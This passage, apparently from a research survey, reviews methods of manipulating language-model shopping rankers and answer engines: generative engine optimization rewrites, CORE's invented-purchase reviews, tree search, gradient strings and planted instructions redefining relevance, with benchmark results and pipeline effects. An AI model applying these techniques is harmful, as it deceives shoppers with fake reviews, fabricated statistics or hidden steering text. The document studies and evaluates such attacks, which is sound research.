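Some of this text is false advertising. CORE's prompt for the review style tells the generator to write as if it had bought the product and compared it with alternatives. Even if everything the review says about the product is true, the purchase is invented, so the review falls under the laws on fake reviews. Text in the reasoning style need not contain any false statement. It could compare the loud grinder with its rivals only on speed and price, where it is better, and never mention noise, so a shop that removed every false claim would leave it in place.

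The bigger difference is that the model reads the text and the shopper may not. A shopper who sees an advertisement usually knows that the seller wrote it and can discount it. An answer engine may show the shopper only a recommendation in its own words, which the seller's argument has already influenced. People vary in what persuades them, but many customers rely on the same model, so a text that sways it can affect the results for everyone who asks a similar question.

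Shoppers who read the planted text may not notice anything wrong. Annotators spotted nearly all of Jin and colleagues' optimized strings and 62% of the reasoning texts, but only 18% of the reviews, not far above the 12% of unedited descriptions they wrongly flagged. The reviews' perplexity was about 32, close to that of ordinary descriptions, so a filter for garbled text would miss them.

In these experiments, the researchers put each draft directly into the ranker's prompt, so the attacker learned the result as soon as the ranker replied. A real seller would usually have to publish the edit and wait for the search system to process it, or practise on a copy of the system with a guessed prompt and a similar model. The copy may not need to be exact, since texts that Pfrommer and colleagues refined on GPT-4 Turbo also raised products' rankings on a commercial model from perplexity.ai.

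## Experiments with rewriting pages for answer engines

Pfrommer et al. and Jin et al. tuned each of their texts to one product by querying a ranker repeatedly. A much simpler method is for a website owner to have a language model rewrite a page once, in a style that answer engines are supposed to favour. The best-known test of this method reported gains of up to about 40%, while a later one found almost no effect. The two teams measured different things, and neither reported checking whether the statistics and quotations it added were true.

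### Nine ways to rewrite a page

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) introduced the term generative engine optimization in *GEO*. They collected 10,000 queries from nine sources, including Bing and Google logs, Reddit questions and Oxford essay questions, and saved the text of the top five Google results for each query. They called the collection GEO-BENCH. Nimase and colleagues reused the name in 2026 for a different benchmark, which rescored some of the same styles.

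For each of 1,000 test queries, Aggarwal and colleagues picked one of the five pages at random and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite it in nine styles. Three styles add evidence (statistics, quotations or citations), one is keyword stuffing, and five make the wording more authoritative, fluent, simple, technical or unusual. GPT-3.5 Turbo then read all five pages and wrote an answer, citing its sources after each sentence. The context was frozen, meaning that the rewritten page was always among the five, and the experiment did not test how the edits would affect a page's Google ranking.

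### Measuring a share of the answer

An answer engine often writes a few paragraphs instead of a ranked list, so Aggarwal and colleagues measured how much of the answer came from each page. Their main measure, the position-adjusted word count, gives more weight to sentences near the top:

score of a page = sum over the sentences citing it of (words × e^(−position / number of sentences)) / words in the answer

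If a sentence cites several pages, the team divides its words equally among them. The team then scales the scores so that they add up to 100% across all pages.

Suppose someone asks an answer engine how to choose a quiet coffee grinder, and it replies with four sentences of 25 words each. The first cites a magazine, the next two cite a forum, and the last cites a seller's page. The seller then adds some figures to the page, and the engine now writes a fifth 25-word sentence about the seller's grinder.

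| Page | Sentences before | Score before | Sentences after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magazine | 1 | 35.0% | 1 | 28.7% |
| Forum | 2, 3 | 48.5% | 2, 3 | 42.7% |
| Seller | 4 | 16.5% | 4, 5 | 28.6% |

The seller's score has risen by 73%, but the answer still cites the seller last. In a list of recommended products, the grinder would have a longer description but the same rank.

For the second measure, subjective impression, GPT-3.5 rates each citation on seven aspects, including relevance, influence on the answer and how likely a reader is to click on it.

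### Where the 40% comes from

Unedited pages scored 19.3% on average, close to the 20% that each would get if five pages shared the answer equally. Adding quotations raised the score to 27.2%, a gain of about eight percentage points, or 41% in relative terms. Adding statistics raised it to 25.2%, while keyword stuffing lowered it to 17.7%. The best style gained 28% on subjective impression.

In a further table in the appendix, averaged over five random seeds, adding quotations raises the score from 19.8% to 27.1%, a relative gain of 37%, and keyword stuffing makes no difference. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey of the field, rejects the 40% figure as a general claim because it is the maximum on one metric in one configuration.

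Relative gains also make changes to little-used pages look large. If one page grows from 2% of an answer to 6% and another shrinks from 40% to 36% to make room for it, the first gains 200% and the second loses only 10%. In another test, Aggarwal and colleagues rewrote all five pages at once. Adding citations raised the visibility of pages that ranked fifth on Google by 115% on average, while pages that ranked first lost 30%. They suggest that rewriting could therefore help small publishers compete with large ones, though a 115% gain may still be a small share of the answer.

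The team also tried the styles on Perplexity, a commercial answer engine, with 200 queries. They uploaded the pages as files, so this test skipped retrieval too. Adding quotations raised the position-adjusted score from 24.1% to 29.1%. Adding citations raised it to 26.8% but lowered the subjective impression score from 24.7 to 19.0, so whether an edit helps can depend on the measure used.

### The same styles measured by rank

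*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested whether rewriting a page gets it cited earlier. The benchmark has over 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents in six domains. Three involve recommending products (retail goods, video games and books), and three involve answering questions (from web searches, news and debates). In the product tasks, the engine reads up to ten descriptions and recommends the best five. GPT-4o-mini did all the rewriting, and GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku served as engines.

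The table compares the two studies. The first column of numbers gives the relative change in a page's share of the answer, calculated from Aggarwal and colleagues' scores. The other columns give the average number of places gained in Puerto and colleagues' tests.

| Style | Share of answer | Retail, GPT-4o-mini | Retail, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Web questions, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations | +41% | +0.06 | −0.50 | 0.00 |
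| Statistics | +31% | −0.07 | −0.82 | −0.53 |
| Fluent wording | +28% | +0.06 | −0.48 | +0.03 |
| Citations | +27% | −0.01 | −0.49 | +0.03 |
| Technical terms | +18% | +0.05 | −0.45 | +0.01 |
| Simple language | +14% | +0.03 | −0.43 | +0.02 |
| Authoritative tone | +10% | +0.11 | −0.53 | −0.04 |
| Unusual words | +6% | +0.09 | −0.52 | −0.07 |

None of these eight styles produced a statistically significant improvement in any domain. Puerto and colleagues added two styles that did slightly better. "Content improvement" combines several of the others and gained 0.18 places in retail. "LLM guidance" puts a structured summary for language models at the top of the page and gained 0.36 places in retail and 0.24 in video games. These three gains were the only significant ones with GPT-4o-mini, and no style produced a significant gain with Claude.

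An average change near zero can include larger moves in both directions. With LLM guidance, 61% of retail products kept their rank, 26% rose and 13% fell. The significance test also could detect only improvements. Adding statistics lowered pages on debate questions by an average of 0.80 places, more than five standard errors, so "no effect" understates the harm from that style.

Puerto and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Aggarwal and colleagues to the choice of measure, because an answer can devote more words to a page without citing it earlier. This is plausible, as the grinder example shows. They also argue that the earlier results support theirs, because scores generally fell when adjusted for position. But eight of the nine styles in Aggarwal and colleagues' study still had position-adjusted scores above the unedited baseline. Puerto and colleagues didn't report word shares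 for their own answers, so the effect of the measure can't be separated from that of newer models and different pages.

Moving a document within the prompt had a much larger effect than rewriting it. When the team put an unedited document first, its citation rank improved by 2.77 places in retail, 1.54 in debates and 0.70 in news with GPT-4o-mini. In retail, putting it second improved its rank by 1.78 places and putting it third by 0.67, and the benefit disappeared by fourth. The pattern was the same but weaker with Claude, where putting the document first in retail improved its rank by 1.61 places.

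Puerto and colleagues conclude that ordinary search engine optimization, which aims to improve a page's place in the retriever's results, still matters more than rewriting the page for the language model. But their experiment measures the value of reaching first position, which may take a publisher months of work or be impossible, while a rewrite takes seconds. A rewrite's small gain may not last, though, because Puerto and colleagues also found that it shrinks as more publishers adopt the same style.

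### An earlier test of what sways an answer

Earlier work suggested that credible-looking style has little influence on language models. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models yes-or-no questions on disputed topics, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, along with one web paragraph for each side. They paired each paragraph with several opposing paragraphs, in both orders, and measured how often the model's answer agreed with it.

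In the next experiment, adding an opening sentence that said the text was about the question made a paragraph win substantially more often. Adding scientific references or more confident wording made no difference or made it win less often. These edits were compared with a trivial one, a closing line thanking the reader, which partly controlled for the effect of changing the text at all.

Wan and colleagues' result differs from Aggarwal and colleagues' finding that citations increase a page's share of the answer. An answer can include two sentences about one page's evidence and still reach another page's conclusion. The models that Wan and colleagues used, such as Llama-2 and GPT-4, are now old, but their result about relevance resembles Tamber and Lin's later finding that rerankers rank passages higher when they repeat the query.

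Wan and colleagues also asked models to rate each paragraph's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. The ratings had little connection with which paragraphs changed the models' answers, so a developer can't find out what sways a model just by asking it.

### Shopping queries and learned prompts

In *E-GEO*, Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) measured rank on a larger set of shopping queries. They took 13,746 requests from a Reddit forum about durable products, had language models rephrase them as questions to a shopping assistant, and paired each with ten Amazon listings. The queries average 59 words and often include a budget, complaints about a previous purchase and a list of preferred features.

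For each of 2,000 test queries, a language model rewrote one randomly chosen listing without seeing the query, since a seller can't know what future customers will ask. Five models then ranked the ten listings: the open models Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.2, and the closed models Gemini 3 Flash Preview, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The writing model mattered even when the prompt was a one-sentence request to make the description rank higher. Averaged over the five rankers, listings rose 0.57 places when Claude rewrote them and 0.56 when GPT-5 did, but fell 0.36 when GPT-4o-mini did. GPT-4o-mini was also the writer in C-SEO Bench, where nearly every style lowered retail products by about half a place with Claude as the engine. Because the drop was so similar across styles, it may have come from the writing model losing useful detail. But Aggarwal and colleagues used an older writing model,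 GPT-3.5 Turbo, and its rewrites still gained a larger share of the answer, so a weak writer can't explain all of the disagreement between the two studies.

Bagga and colleagues next wrote fifteen more detailed prompts, each for a particular style, and had GPT-4.1 use them. Eleven did worse than the one-sentence request. They then improved each prompt automatically:

1. GPT-4.1 rewrites 100 listings using the current prompt.
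2. Four models rank the lists with and without the rewrites.
3. GPT-4.1 reads the results of all the attempts so far and writes a new prompt, aiming to help most with the ranker where the current one does worst.

After 20 rounds, the team kept the prompt that did best on a separate set of 500 listings. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were not used in this process, so their results test whether the prompts work on other rankers. The table gives the average number of places gained across all five rankers for some of the fifteen starting styles.

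| Starting style | Original prompt | Learned prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Formatted like a language model's output | +0.14 | +0.16 |
| List of questions and answers | +0.05 | +0.18 |
| Advantages over competitors | +0.03 | +0.26 |
| Unusual words | −0.27 | +0.29 |
| Authoritative tone | −0.64 | +0.12 |
| Advertisement | −1.82 | +0.20 |
| Short story | −4.36 | −0.25 |

Most of the improvement came from repairing bad prompts. The best learned prompt gained less than a third of a place on average, about half of what GPT-5 or Claude gained when they rewrote pages using the one-sentence request. When GPT-5 was the ranker, no learned prompt gained more than 0.11 places.

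The learned prompts became more alike. They usually contained instructions to match what buyers are likely to search for, use plenty of keywords, make the structure easy to scan, and keep the original facts intact. Length alone was almost unrelated to the gain.

These effects are far smaller than those of CORE, which put a product first about 80% of the time. Bagga and colleagues used a writing model that, unlike the one in Jin and colleagues' method, had to stay factual and saw neither the query nor the competing listings. They also asked the ranking model to identify misleading products. The comparison suggests that general style advice achieves much less than text written for a specific query and set of competitors, although the studies differ in too many ways to tell which restriction matters most.

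### Learning what an engine prefers

*What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) starts from an engine's behaviour instead of a list of styles. It develops rewriting models with three sets of queries and tests them on engines built from Gemini, GPT and Claude. It scores the usefulness of the answer as well as the page's visibility. Aggarwal and colleagues' measures can't reveal a loss of usefulness, because a page that fills much of a good answer with irrelevant quotations would score higher. However, some of the 2025 paper's usefulness measures need a reference answer, which only one of its three query sets provides.

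*AgenticGEO* (2026) presents a rewriting system meant to keep improving its own strategies. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* groups such systems with E-GEO and notes that they rely on fixed contexts and have substantial costs. A learned preference could also go out of date when the engine's developer changes the model, so the seller may have to pay to relearn it.

### Where honest editing ends

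The seller of the quiet grinder could edit its page to add the noise level from a laboratory test, change "quiet" to "exceptionally quiet", or claim, without surveying any owners, that 94% of them find it the quietest grinder they have used.

The first edit gives the engine better evidence, and a higher rank would help a customer who wants a quiet grinder. The third edit is fraud, but both add a number to the page, so both would count as adding statistics in these experiments. An engine that reads only the page cannot tell them apart. The honesty of the styles that gained most in Aggarwal and colleagues' tests therefore depends entirely on whether the added material is true.

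Aggarwal and colleagues report no check of whether the added claims are true. One of their examples attributes a figure for Swiss chocolate consumption to a survey by a named research group, and the page's visibility rises by 132%. Another adds the claim that the use of robots increased by 70% over the past decade, and visibility rises by 66%. A figure that wasn't on the page before is a new claim, but they describe such edits as adding no substantial new information and class statistics with the styles that only improve the presentation of existing content. Puerto and colleagues reused the prompts for their eight older styles and report no truth check either. Since statistics often lowered rank in their tests, inventing them may not even improve a page's rank.

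Bagga and colleagues did check their rewrites for faithfulness. Three volunteers compared 100 of them with the original listings and gave an average score of 91 out of 100, with none below 77. The check covered only one learned prompt, and it measured agreement with the seller's earlier text, so a rewrite that repeated a false claim from the original listing would lose no marks for it.

Bagga and colleagues also tested fourteen dishonest prompts, such as ones to fabricate statistics, awards or reviews. The rankers had instructions to identify and demote manipulative products, and the attacks they caught most often also caused the largest drops in rank. The team then had GPT-4.1 revise some of these prompts to rank well without being noticed. With the original prompt for extreme superlatives, all rewrites were flagged and products lost 4.14 places on GPT-5. With the final version, under 8%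 were flagged and products gained 0.52 places. The revised prompts specified neutral, trustworthy prose, and Bagga and colleagues conclude that gains come from better content and not from manipulation. Their results show that these rankers penalize text that looks manipulative. The rankers could still miss a false figure in sober prose, and the faithfulness check did not cover the rewrites from these attacks.

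*Generative Search Optimization*, a guide from the marketing agency Seer Interactive, includes a ready-made prompt that tells the model to cite credible sources and adds that it "may invent these sources". The prompts in *AgenticGEO* forbid invented sources and quotations. That is better practice, but quotations still need to be checked, because a model that writes them from memory can get them wrong even when told not to invent them.

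Checking a citation also takes more than opening the link. *GEO-Flag* (2026) describes a system that detects optimized pages, then grades their citations by how accountable the source is and whether its content is accessible. It warns that a link can work and the linked page can support the claim, even though someone created that page to support it. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026) introduces flags for statistics that may be unfaithful and examines how applying the flags changes a product's visibility.

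Edits to tone are harder to classify. "Exceptionally quiet" is vague enough to pass as ordinary sales talk, but replacing "may be quieter" with "is quieter" changes the claim. Sellers have little reason to make that change, since in the experiments an authoritative tone barely changed citation rank with GPT-4o-mini and lowered it in the E-GEO tests. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) judges an edit by what it does for the reader. It accepts edits that make a page clearer and its sources easier to trace, and it rejects fabricated authority, misleading numbers, hidden instructions and attempts to steer a model away from competing evidence. The last of these would rule out a one-sided comparison even if every statement in it were true.

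Even a change of layout can come close to a planted instruction. *VoteGEO-Bench* (2026), which studies how rewriting affects visibility in elections, counts a version of LLM guidance among the strategies that leave a page's facts unchanged. This version adds headings, summaries, a block that gives the page's citation priority, and a closing section on why the page deserves to be cited. The last two can be accurate, but they address the model and argue for the page's place in the answer instead of informing the reader about its subject.

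## Comparing the methods under one protocol and through a whole pipeline

The experiments so far used different products, prompts and definitions of success, so their figures can't be used to tell which kind of planted text works best. Two studies from 2026 compare the methods more directly. Nimase and colleagues tested fifteen methods on the same lists with the same ranking prompt. Yin and colleagues tested seven attacks in a complete pipeline, where a retriever first has to find the edited product. In both studies, text that a language model had refined by querying a ranker worked best, and strings optimized by gradient had almost no effect. Planted instructions, which only the pipeline study tested, worked well on the reranker but often made the product drop out of the retrieved results.

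### Fifteen methods on the same lists

Nimase and colleagues took their data from five existing collections, including Kumar and Lakkaraju's fictitious catalogues, a shortened version of Pfrommer and colleagues' product pages and a sample from C-SEO Bench. These gave 83 lists of seven to ten items. They made each item the target in turn, leaving the text of the others unchanged, for a total of 729 targets. They gave the model a category, such as blenders, and told it to rank every item from best to worst.

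The table shows the normalized rank gain of eleven methods on four LLM rankers and one cross-encoder, BGE. Each figure averages the five collections with equal weight. Even a perfect method would score about 0.5, because the targets include items that already rank high. In a list of ten, the average starting rank is 5.5, so moving every item to first place gains 4.5 places on average, out of a possible nine.

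| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o-mini | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | BGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 0.179 | 0.096 | 0.187 | 0.160 | 0.129 |
| Content improvement | 0.125 | 0.082 | 0.279 | 0.104 | 0.122 |
| Quotations | 0.105 | 0.071 | 0.177 | 0.143 | −0.103 |
| Citations | 0.098 | 0.070 | 0.172 | 0.144 | 0.004 |
| Statistics | 0.090 | 0.048 | 0.149 | 0.106 | −0.029 |
| Authoritative tone | 0.083 | 0.048 | 0.096 | 0.075 | 0.051 |
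| LLM guidance | 0.079 | 0.079 | 0.146 | 0.085 | 0.288 |
| Promotional snippet, one call | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.135 |
| StealthRank | 0.031 | 0.034 | 0.005 | 0.031 | 0.115 |
| RAF | 0.026 | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.046 |
| Kumar and Lakkaraju's strings | 0.013 | −0.002 | 0.019 | 0.009 | 0.015 |

The other four methods are rewriting styles (fluent, simple, technical and unusual wording), and none gained more than 0.03 on any LLM ranker. The last row covers only 30 targets because Kumar and Lakkaraju's software produced valid strings for just one of the five collections.

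On Llama-3.1-8B, the main ranker, tree search raised targets by the equivalent of 1.6 places in a list of ten and moved 24% of them into first place from lower positions. Content improvement, a single rewrite by GPT-4o-mini, raised targets by 1.1 places and moved 22% into first. The difference is not statistically significant after Nimase and colleagues correct for the number of methods compared. The three gradient methods raised targets by between a tenth and a third of a place.

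These results fill two gaps in Pfrommer and colleagues' work on tree search, which didn't show how much the search itself contributed or whether praise works without commands. In the benchmark, the same 8-billion-parameter model wrote both the one-call snippets and the tree-search texts, and searching more than tripled the gain. The comparison is imperfect because only the tree-search prompt lists the competing products. Nimase and colleagues also told the writing model not to address the ranker, so the results show that refined sales copy can raise a product's rank without a command.

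Some of the search's successes are luck, because it tries each draft on two random product orders and stops once the target ranks first. Among the targets that reached first place during the search, 78% still ranked first over ten new orders. Using a larger writing model, with 14 billion parameters, didn't help. It gained 0.177.

Gains varied widely between collections. Tree search gained 0.32 on Pfrommer and colleagues' products, but no method gained more than 0.07 on one set of three catalogues from Kumar and Lakkaraju. RAF gained 0.18 on Pfrommer and colleagues' products but slightly lowered its targets on two other collections, so a researcher who tested only those products would have ranked it among the stronger methods.

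### Prompt transfer

Tree search had an advantage in this benchmark because it was the only method that used Nimase and colleagues' scoring prompt while producing its text. It tested its drafts with that prompt on Llama-3.1-8B.

Each gradient method optimized its strings under its own prompt. RAF's prompt, for example, asks the model for a JSON list, while the benchmark asks for a numbered list. There is little reason to expect tokens chosen under one prompt to have the same effect under another. The benchmark tests the gradient methods only under prompt transfer, which is the ability of a string to keep working when the prompt changes.

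The rewriting styles and the one-call snippets are also being used with this prompt for the first time, but a new prompt is less of a disadvantage for them because they were never tuned to one. A claim that a blender is quiet and powerful also means the same thing in a numbered list as in JSON.

Nimase and colleagues conclude that an attacker's access to the model doesn't predict the strength of the attack. That holds for an attacker who has the model's weights but not the shop's prompt, which is realistic when a shop uses an open model. An attacker who had both could do better. Nimase and colleagues say the direct test would be a gradient attack optimized on the deployed prompt, which they did not run.

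The tree-search texts carry over to other models. Nimase and colleagues reused the texts from the Llama search on the other rankers, and the texts gained 0.160 on Qwen2.5-14B and 0.187 on Mistral-7B, about as much as on Llama. All the rankers received the same prompt, though, so the benchmark doesn't show how well tree search would work under a prompt that wasn't used during the search.

### One set of strings, two scripts

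Nimase and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that test conditions matter. They scored the same StealthRank strings with the same ranker, Llama-3.1-8B, first using StealthRank's released script and then using the benchmark's shared protocol.

| Collection | StealthRank's own script | Shared protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Pfrommer and colleagues' products, shortened | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Kumar and Lakkaraju's three catalogues | 0.43 | 0.03 |
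| Advertisements (RewriteToRank) | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Four further catalogues by Kumar and Lakkaraju | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| C-SEO Bench | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The second row largely explains why Tang and colleagues found that their StealthRank strings gave products an average rank of 1.5 on Llama-3.1-8B, while Xing and colleagues measured 6.4. Both used lists of ten products (books, cameras or coffee machines), as this row does. In such a list, a gain of 0.43 is 3.9 places, enough to move a product from the middle (5.5) to 1.6, while a gain of 0.03 would move it only to 5.2. The original result therefore seems to be reproducible, but only with the original script.

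StealthRank's script differs from the shared protocol's in four ways. It wraps the prompt in the chat template of the older Llama-2, the fixed markers that separate the developer's text from the user's. It also lists the products in another format and words the query differently. Only the shared protocol takes the median rank over ten product orders.

The median alone can hide an effect that appears in only some orders. Suppose a product ranks eighth in all ten orders without the string. With the string, it ranks first in four orders and stays eighth in the other six. Its average rank improves from 8 to 5.2, a normalized gain of 0.31, but its median rank is still 8, a gain of zero. A seller might still be satisfied with ranking first in 40% of the orders.

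Nimase and colleagues did not change the four factors one at a time, so they can't say which caused the drop. A mismatched chat template is unlikely to explain it by itself, because when they reran StealthRank's search with Llama-3.1's own template, the new strings gained 0.031 under the shared protocol, less than the released strings' 0.051.

### A cross-encoder's different order

Largely the same methods worked on all four LLM rankers. Nimase and colleagues ordered the methods by effectiveness on each ranker and compared the orders using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.84 to 0.94 between pairs of LLM rankers, but only 0.17 to 0.59 between the BGE cross-encoder and the LLM rankers.

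LLM guidance produced the largest gain on the cross-encoder, 0.288. This style puts a summary at the top that repeats the product type, which is also the entire query in this benchmark. Adding quotations raised items on all four LLM rankers but lowered them on the cross-encoder. StealthRank's strings, which had almost no effect on any LLM ranker, gained 0.115 on the cross-encoder. Nimase and colleagues suggest this is because the strings repeat words such as "blender".

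This fits the earlier experiments on rerankers that score one document at a time, where repeating the query worked well. It also means a seller who doesn't know which kind of reranker a shop uses would do best with tree search, content improvement, LLM guidance or even a one-call snippet, all of which gained on both kinds. However, the benchmark has only one cross-encoder, and its one-word queries may exaggerate the value of naming the product type.

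### From an edited listing to a recommendation

The benchmark passes every edited item directly to the ranker, so it uses a frozen context, as the earlier papers did. *Rag ’n Roll* (2024) had already objected that researchers mostly studied indirect prompt injection in isolation from the surrounding systems. Yin and colleagues applied the same objection to ranking attacks on products. They edit a listing in the Amazon data, rebuild the retriever's index with the edited text and rerun the query from the start.

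The experiment used 200 queries with BM25 and 200 with a dense retriever. For each query, the target products were those the reranker had placed tenth and sixth before any edit. The tenth is the last product the reranker reads, and the sixth is just outside the five that go on to the generator. Qwen3-8B served as both reranker and generator. The attack succeeded if the generator included the target product in its three recommendations.

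One attack plants Qian and colleagues' instruction redefining relevance in the 200 tenth-placed products of the BM25 set. In the frozen version of the test, each product keeps its slot among the ten candidates regardless of the edit. The reranker lifts 130 of the 200 into its top five, and the generator recommends 82. When BM25 searches the rebuilt index, it finds only 101 of the 200 products. The reranker passes 31 of those to the generator, which recommends 24, so the success rate falls from 41% to 12%.

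CORE's reasoning style, by contrast, gets more products recommended in the full pipeline than in the frozen test, where every product is guaranteed a place among the reranker's candidates. In the frozen test, 120 of the 200 products reach the generator, which recommends 89. In the full pipeline, BM25 retrieves 182, the reranker sends 125 of those to the generator, and the generator recommends 96.

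The next table shows the results for products placed tenth, as percentages averaged over the two retrievers. The first column of numbers is for a setup with no reranker, where the generator reads all ten candidates with the edited product last. The frozen test includes the reranker.

| Attack | Generator alone | Frozen test | Pipeline: retrieved | Pipeline: reaches generator | Pipeline: recommended |
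|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE, reasoning | 31 | 50 | 95 | 68 | 54 |
| CORE, review | 30 | 55 | 92 | 61 | 47 |
| Tree search | 78 | 57 | 88 | 43 | 40 |
| Planted instruction | 11 | 44 | 59 | 21 | 15 |
| RAF | 2 | 2 | 77 | 4 | 2 |
| StealthRank | 1 | 2 | 77 | 5 | 1 |
| Kumar and Lakkaraju's strings | 1 | 1 | 71 | 2 | 1 |

The four highest final rates are 53.5%, 46.7%, 40.2% and 14.7%. Each rate comes from about 400 trials, so chance could explain part of the gap between CORE's two styles, but not the gap between either style and the planted instruction.

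Yin and colleagues' conclusion that frozen tests substantially overstate how well attacks work holds on average for tenth-placed products but not for sixth-placed ones. For tenth-placed products, the mean success rate of the seven attacks falls from 30% in the frozen test to about 23% in the pipeline. For sixth-placed products, the mean is 33% in both, although CORE's reasoning style rises from 56% to 69.5% and its review style from 58% to about 66%, while the planted instruction falls from 45% to 29%. A frozen test can therefore overstate or understate an attack's success, depending on how the edit affects retrieval.

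### Why retrieval drops instructions and favours query-like text

BM25 adds up a contribution from each query word. With common settings, the contribution of one word is

*w* × 2.2*f* / (*f* + 0.3 + 0.9 × length / average length)

where *w* is larger for rarer words and *f* is how often the word occurs in the description. Suppose the loud electric grinder has a description of average length that contains "grinder" twice. The word contributes 1.38*w*. If the seller adds an instruction as long as the description itself, the length doubles and the contribution falls to 1.07*w*. If the seller instead adds the same amount of buying advice that mentions "grinder" four more times, it rises to 1.63*w*.

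Planted text has a similar effect with a dense retriever, but it works by changing the description's embedding. Text about markers and passages moves the embedding away from the query's, while text about choosing a grinder moves it closer. The dense retriever still found 68% of the tenth-placed products with a planted instruction, compared with 50.5% for BM25.

CORE's reasoning style benefits from this because its template leads the writing model to repeat the customer's query. The dense retriever found 98.5% of those products, and this was the only case where the choice of retriever clearly mattered. On the 55 queries that both sets shared, dense retrieval ranked the product about two places higher than BM25 did. However, the text was written for a known query, and Yin and colleagues tested it only on that query. A seller has to show the same description to all customers, and repeating "quiet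 electric coffee grinder" may not help much when someone searches for an espresso gift.

Retrieval accounts for only part of the planted instruction's drop in effectiveness. With BM25, the reranker put 65% of the products with instructions in its top five in the frozen test, but only 31% of those that BM25 had found itself. The product's position in the reranker's input may explain this gap. The frozen test always puts the tenth-placed product last, where planted instructions work best on this model, whereas a product that a real retriever finds can be in any of the ten slots. Yin and colleagues did not separate the effect of position from others, such as differences between the products that survive retrieval and those that don't.

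### The reranker lifts some attacks and cuts others off

A reranker gives an attacker a second model to influence, but it also lets the shop discard products. Yin and colleagues measured both effects on products the retriever had ranked tenth, keeping retrieval frozen. They compared a generator that read the ten products in the retriever's order, one that read all ten in the reranker's order, and one that read only the reranker's top five.

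Putting the products in the reranker's order raised the share of attacks that succeeded by 16.5 percentage points on average. The gain was 25.5 points for the planted instruction, tree search and the two CORE styles, and 4.5 points for the gradient strings. The first four methods reached an average rank of about 3.25. Part of this gain may not come from the planted text. A product in last place can't fall, so even a reranker that ignored the planted text would raise such products on average, and the experiment has no unedited products for comparison.

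Cutting the list to five lowered results by 4.6 points on average. The planted instruction lost almost no points, because when it worked it put the product well inside the top five. Tree search lost 17 points, which left it 5.8 points below its result with no reranker.

The same weakness shows up in the pipeline results. When the generator read the tree-search texts directly, it recommended 78% of the tenth-placed products, far more than for any other attack. But the reranker put many of them between sixth and tenth, so the generator never received them. Yin and colleagues observe that text optimized for one stage doesn't necessarily work at the others. Their version of tree search follows Pfrommer and colleagues in showing the writing model examples that order the system to promote the product. Nimase and colleagues forbid the writing model to give orders, so their study and Yin's tested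 rather different texts under the same name.

The reranker helped CORE. Its texts succeeded against the generator about 30% of the time when the generator was given all ten products directly, and 47% to 54% of the time in the full pipeline. Dropping the reranker would remove this weakness but also make a shop's results worse, since reranking raised nDCG@5 (nDCG@10 limited to the top five) from 0.61 to 0.68 with BM25 and from 0.68 to 0.72 with dense retrieval.

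### Opposite position biases

An edited product's slot in the input also affects how well it does, and the better slot differs between the reranker and the generator. Yin and colleagues swapped each edited product between the sixth and tenth slots, leaving the other eight products in place. They then gave the same ten products to the reranker and, separately, to the generator. The table shows the results in percent for products originally ranked sixth.

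| Attack | Reranker puts it in top three, from slot 6 | From slot 10 | Generator recommends it, from slot 6 | From slot 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | 49 | 84 | 27 | 22 |
| CORE, review | 55 | 74 | 65 | 51 |
| CORE, reasoning | 55 | 72 | 62 | 50 |
| Tree search | 48 | 77 | 82 | 71 |

The reranker favoured edited products that came last, and the generator favoured those that came earlier, even though both were Qwen3-8B and differed only in prompt and task. Yin and colleagues relate the first bias to a known tendency of language models to use the beginning and end of a long prompt better than the middle, and the second to a preference for early items that other researchers have found in recommendation tests.

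In a pipeline, the two biases can help an attacker one after the other. A product that barely makes the retriever's list enters the reranker's prompt in a favourable slot. If the reranker then promotes it, it enters the generator's prompt near the top, which is favourable there.

Two slots are too few to show how either bias varies with position. The gradient strings serve as a rough control because they hardly worked. Moving them from the sixth slot to the tenth lowered their rates at the generator by three to seven points, so the generator probably favors the sixth slot over the tenth for any product. The same move raised their rates at the reranker by at most three points, but those rates were so close to zero that a preference would be hard to detect.

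### The pipeline is not what defeats gradient strings

Yin and colleagues' figures show that gradient strings had already failed in the frozen test, although the paper presents this failure as one of the results of testing the whole pipeline. In the frozen test, the generator recommended between 0.5% and 2.5% of tenth-placed products. With no reranker either, the rates were 1% to 2%. The retriever did lose about a quarter of the edited products, but success rates were already too low for this to make much difference.

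This happened even though the conditions favoured the attacker. Yin and colleagues optimized the strings on Qwen3-8B, the same model that later read them, and appearing anywhere among three recommendations is easier than ranking first, which the strings were optimized to do. The searches also took a long time. RAF needed about 40 minutes per query on a high-end processor, while tree search and CORE needed about four hours for a set of 200 queries.

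The starting point was harder than in the original papers, though. Tang and colleagues and Xing and colleagues averaged over products from all parts of the list, whereas the reranker had put every target here last. Sixth-placed products did a little better, with final success rates between 2.5% and 4.5%. Yin and colleagues also halved the number of search steps for Kumar and Lakkaraju's method, after a check on 50 queries mostly showed no improvement beyond that point.

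### How far the pipeline results apply

All of these results depend on Qwen3-8B, which did the reranking, wrote the recommendations and drafted CORE's texts. Yin and colleagues chose it partly because their earlier study had found it both effective and highly vulnerable. In that study, the success rate of planted instructions varied widely between models, and in Nimase and colleagues' benchmark the gain from content improvement was 3.4 times as large on Mistral-7B as on GPT-4o-mini. The order of the attacks may carry over to other models better than the percentages do. Yin and colleagues explain that switching models would also change which products rank sixth and tenth, so results from two models would not cover the same targets.

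The reranker was given only each product's title and bullet points. A real shop also has ratings, sales figures and returns, which a seller can't rewrite at will, so a listing with persuasive text but a two-star rating might still rank low.

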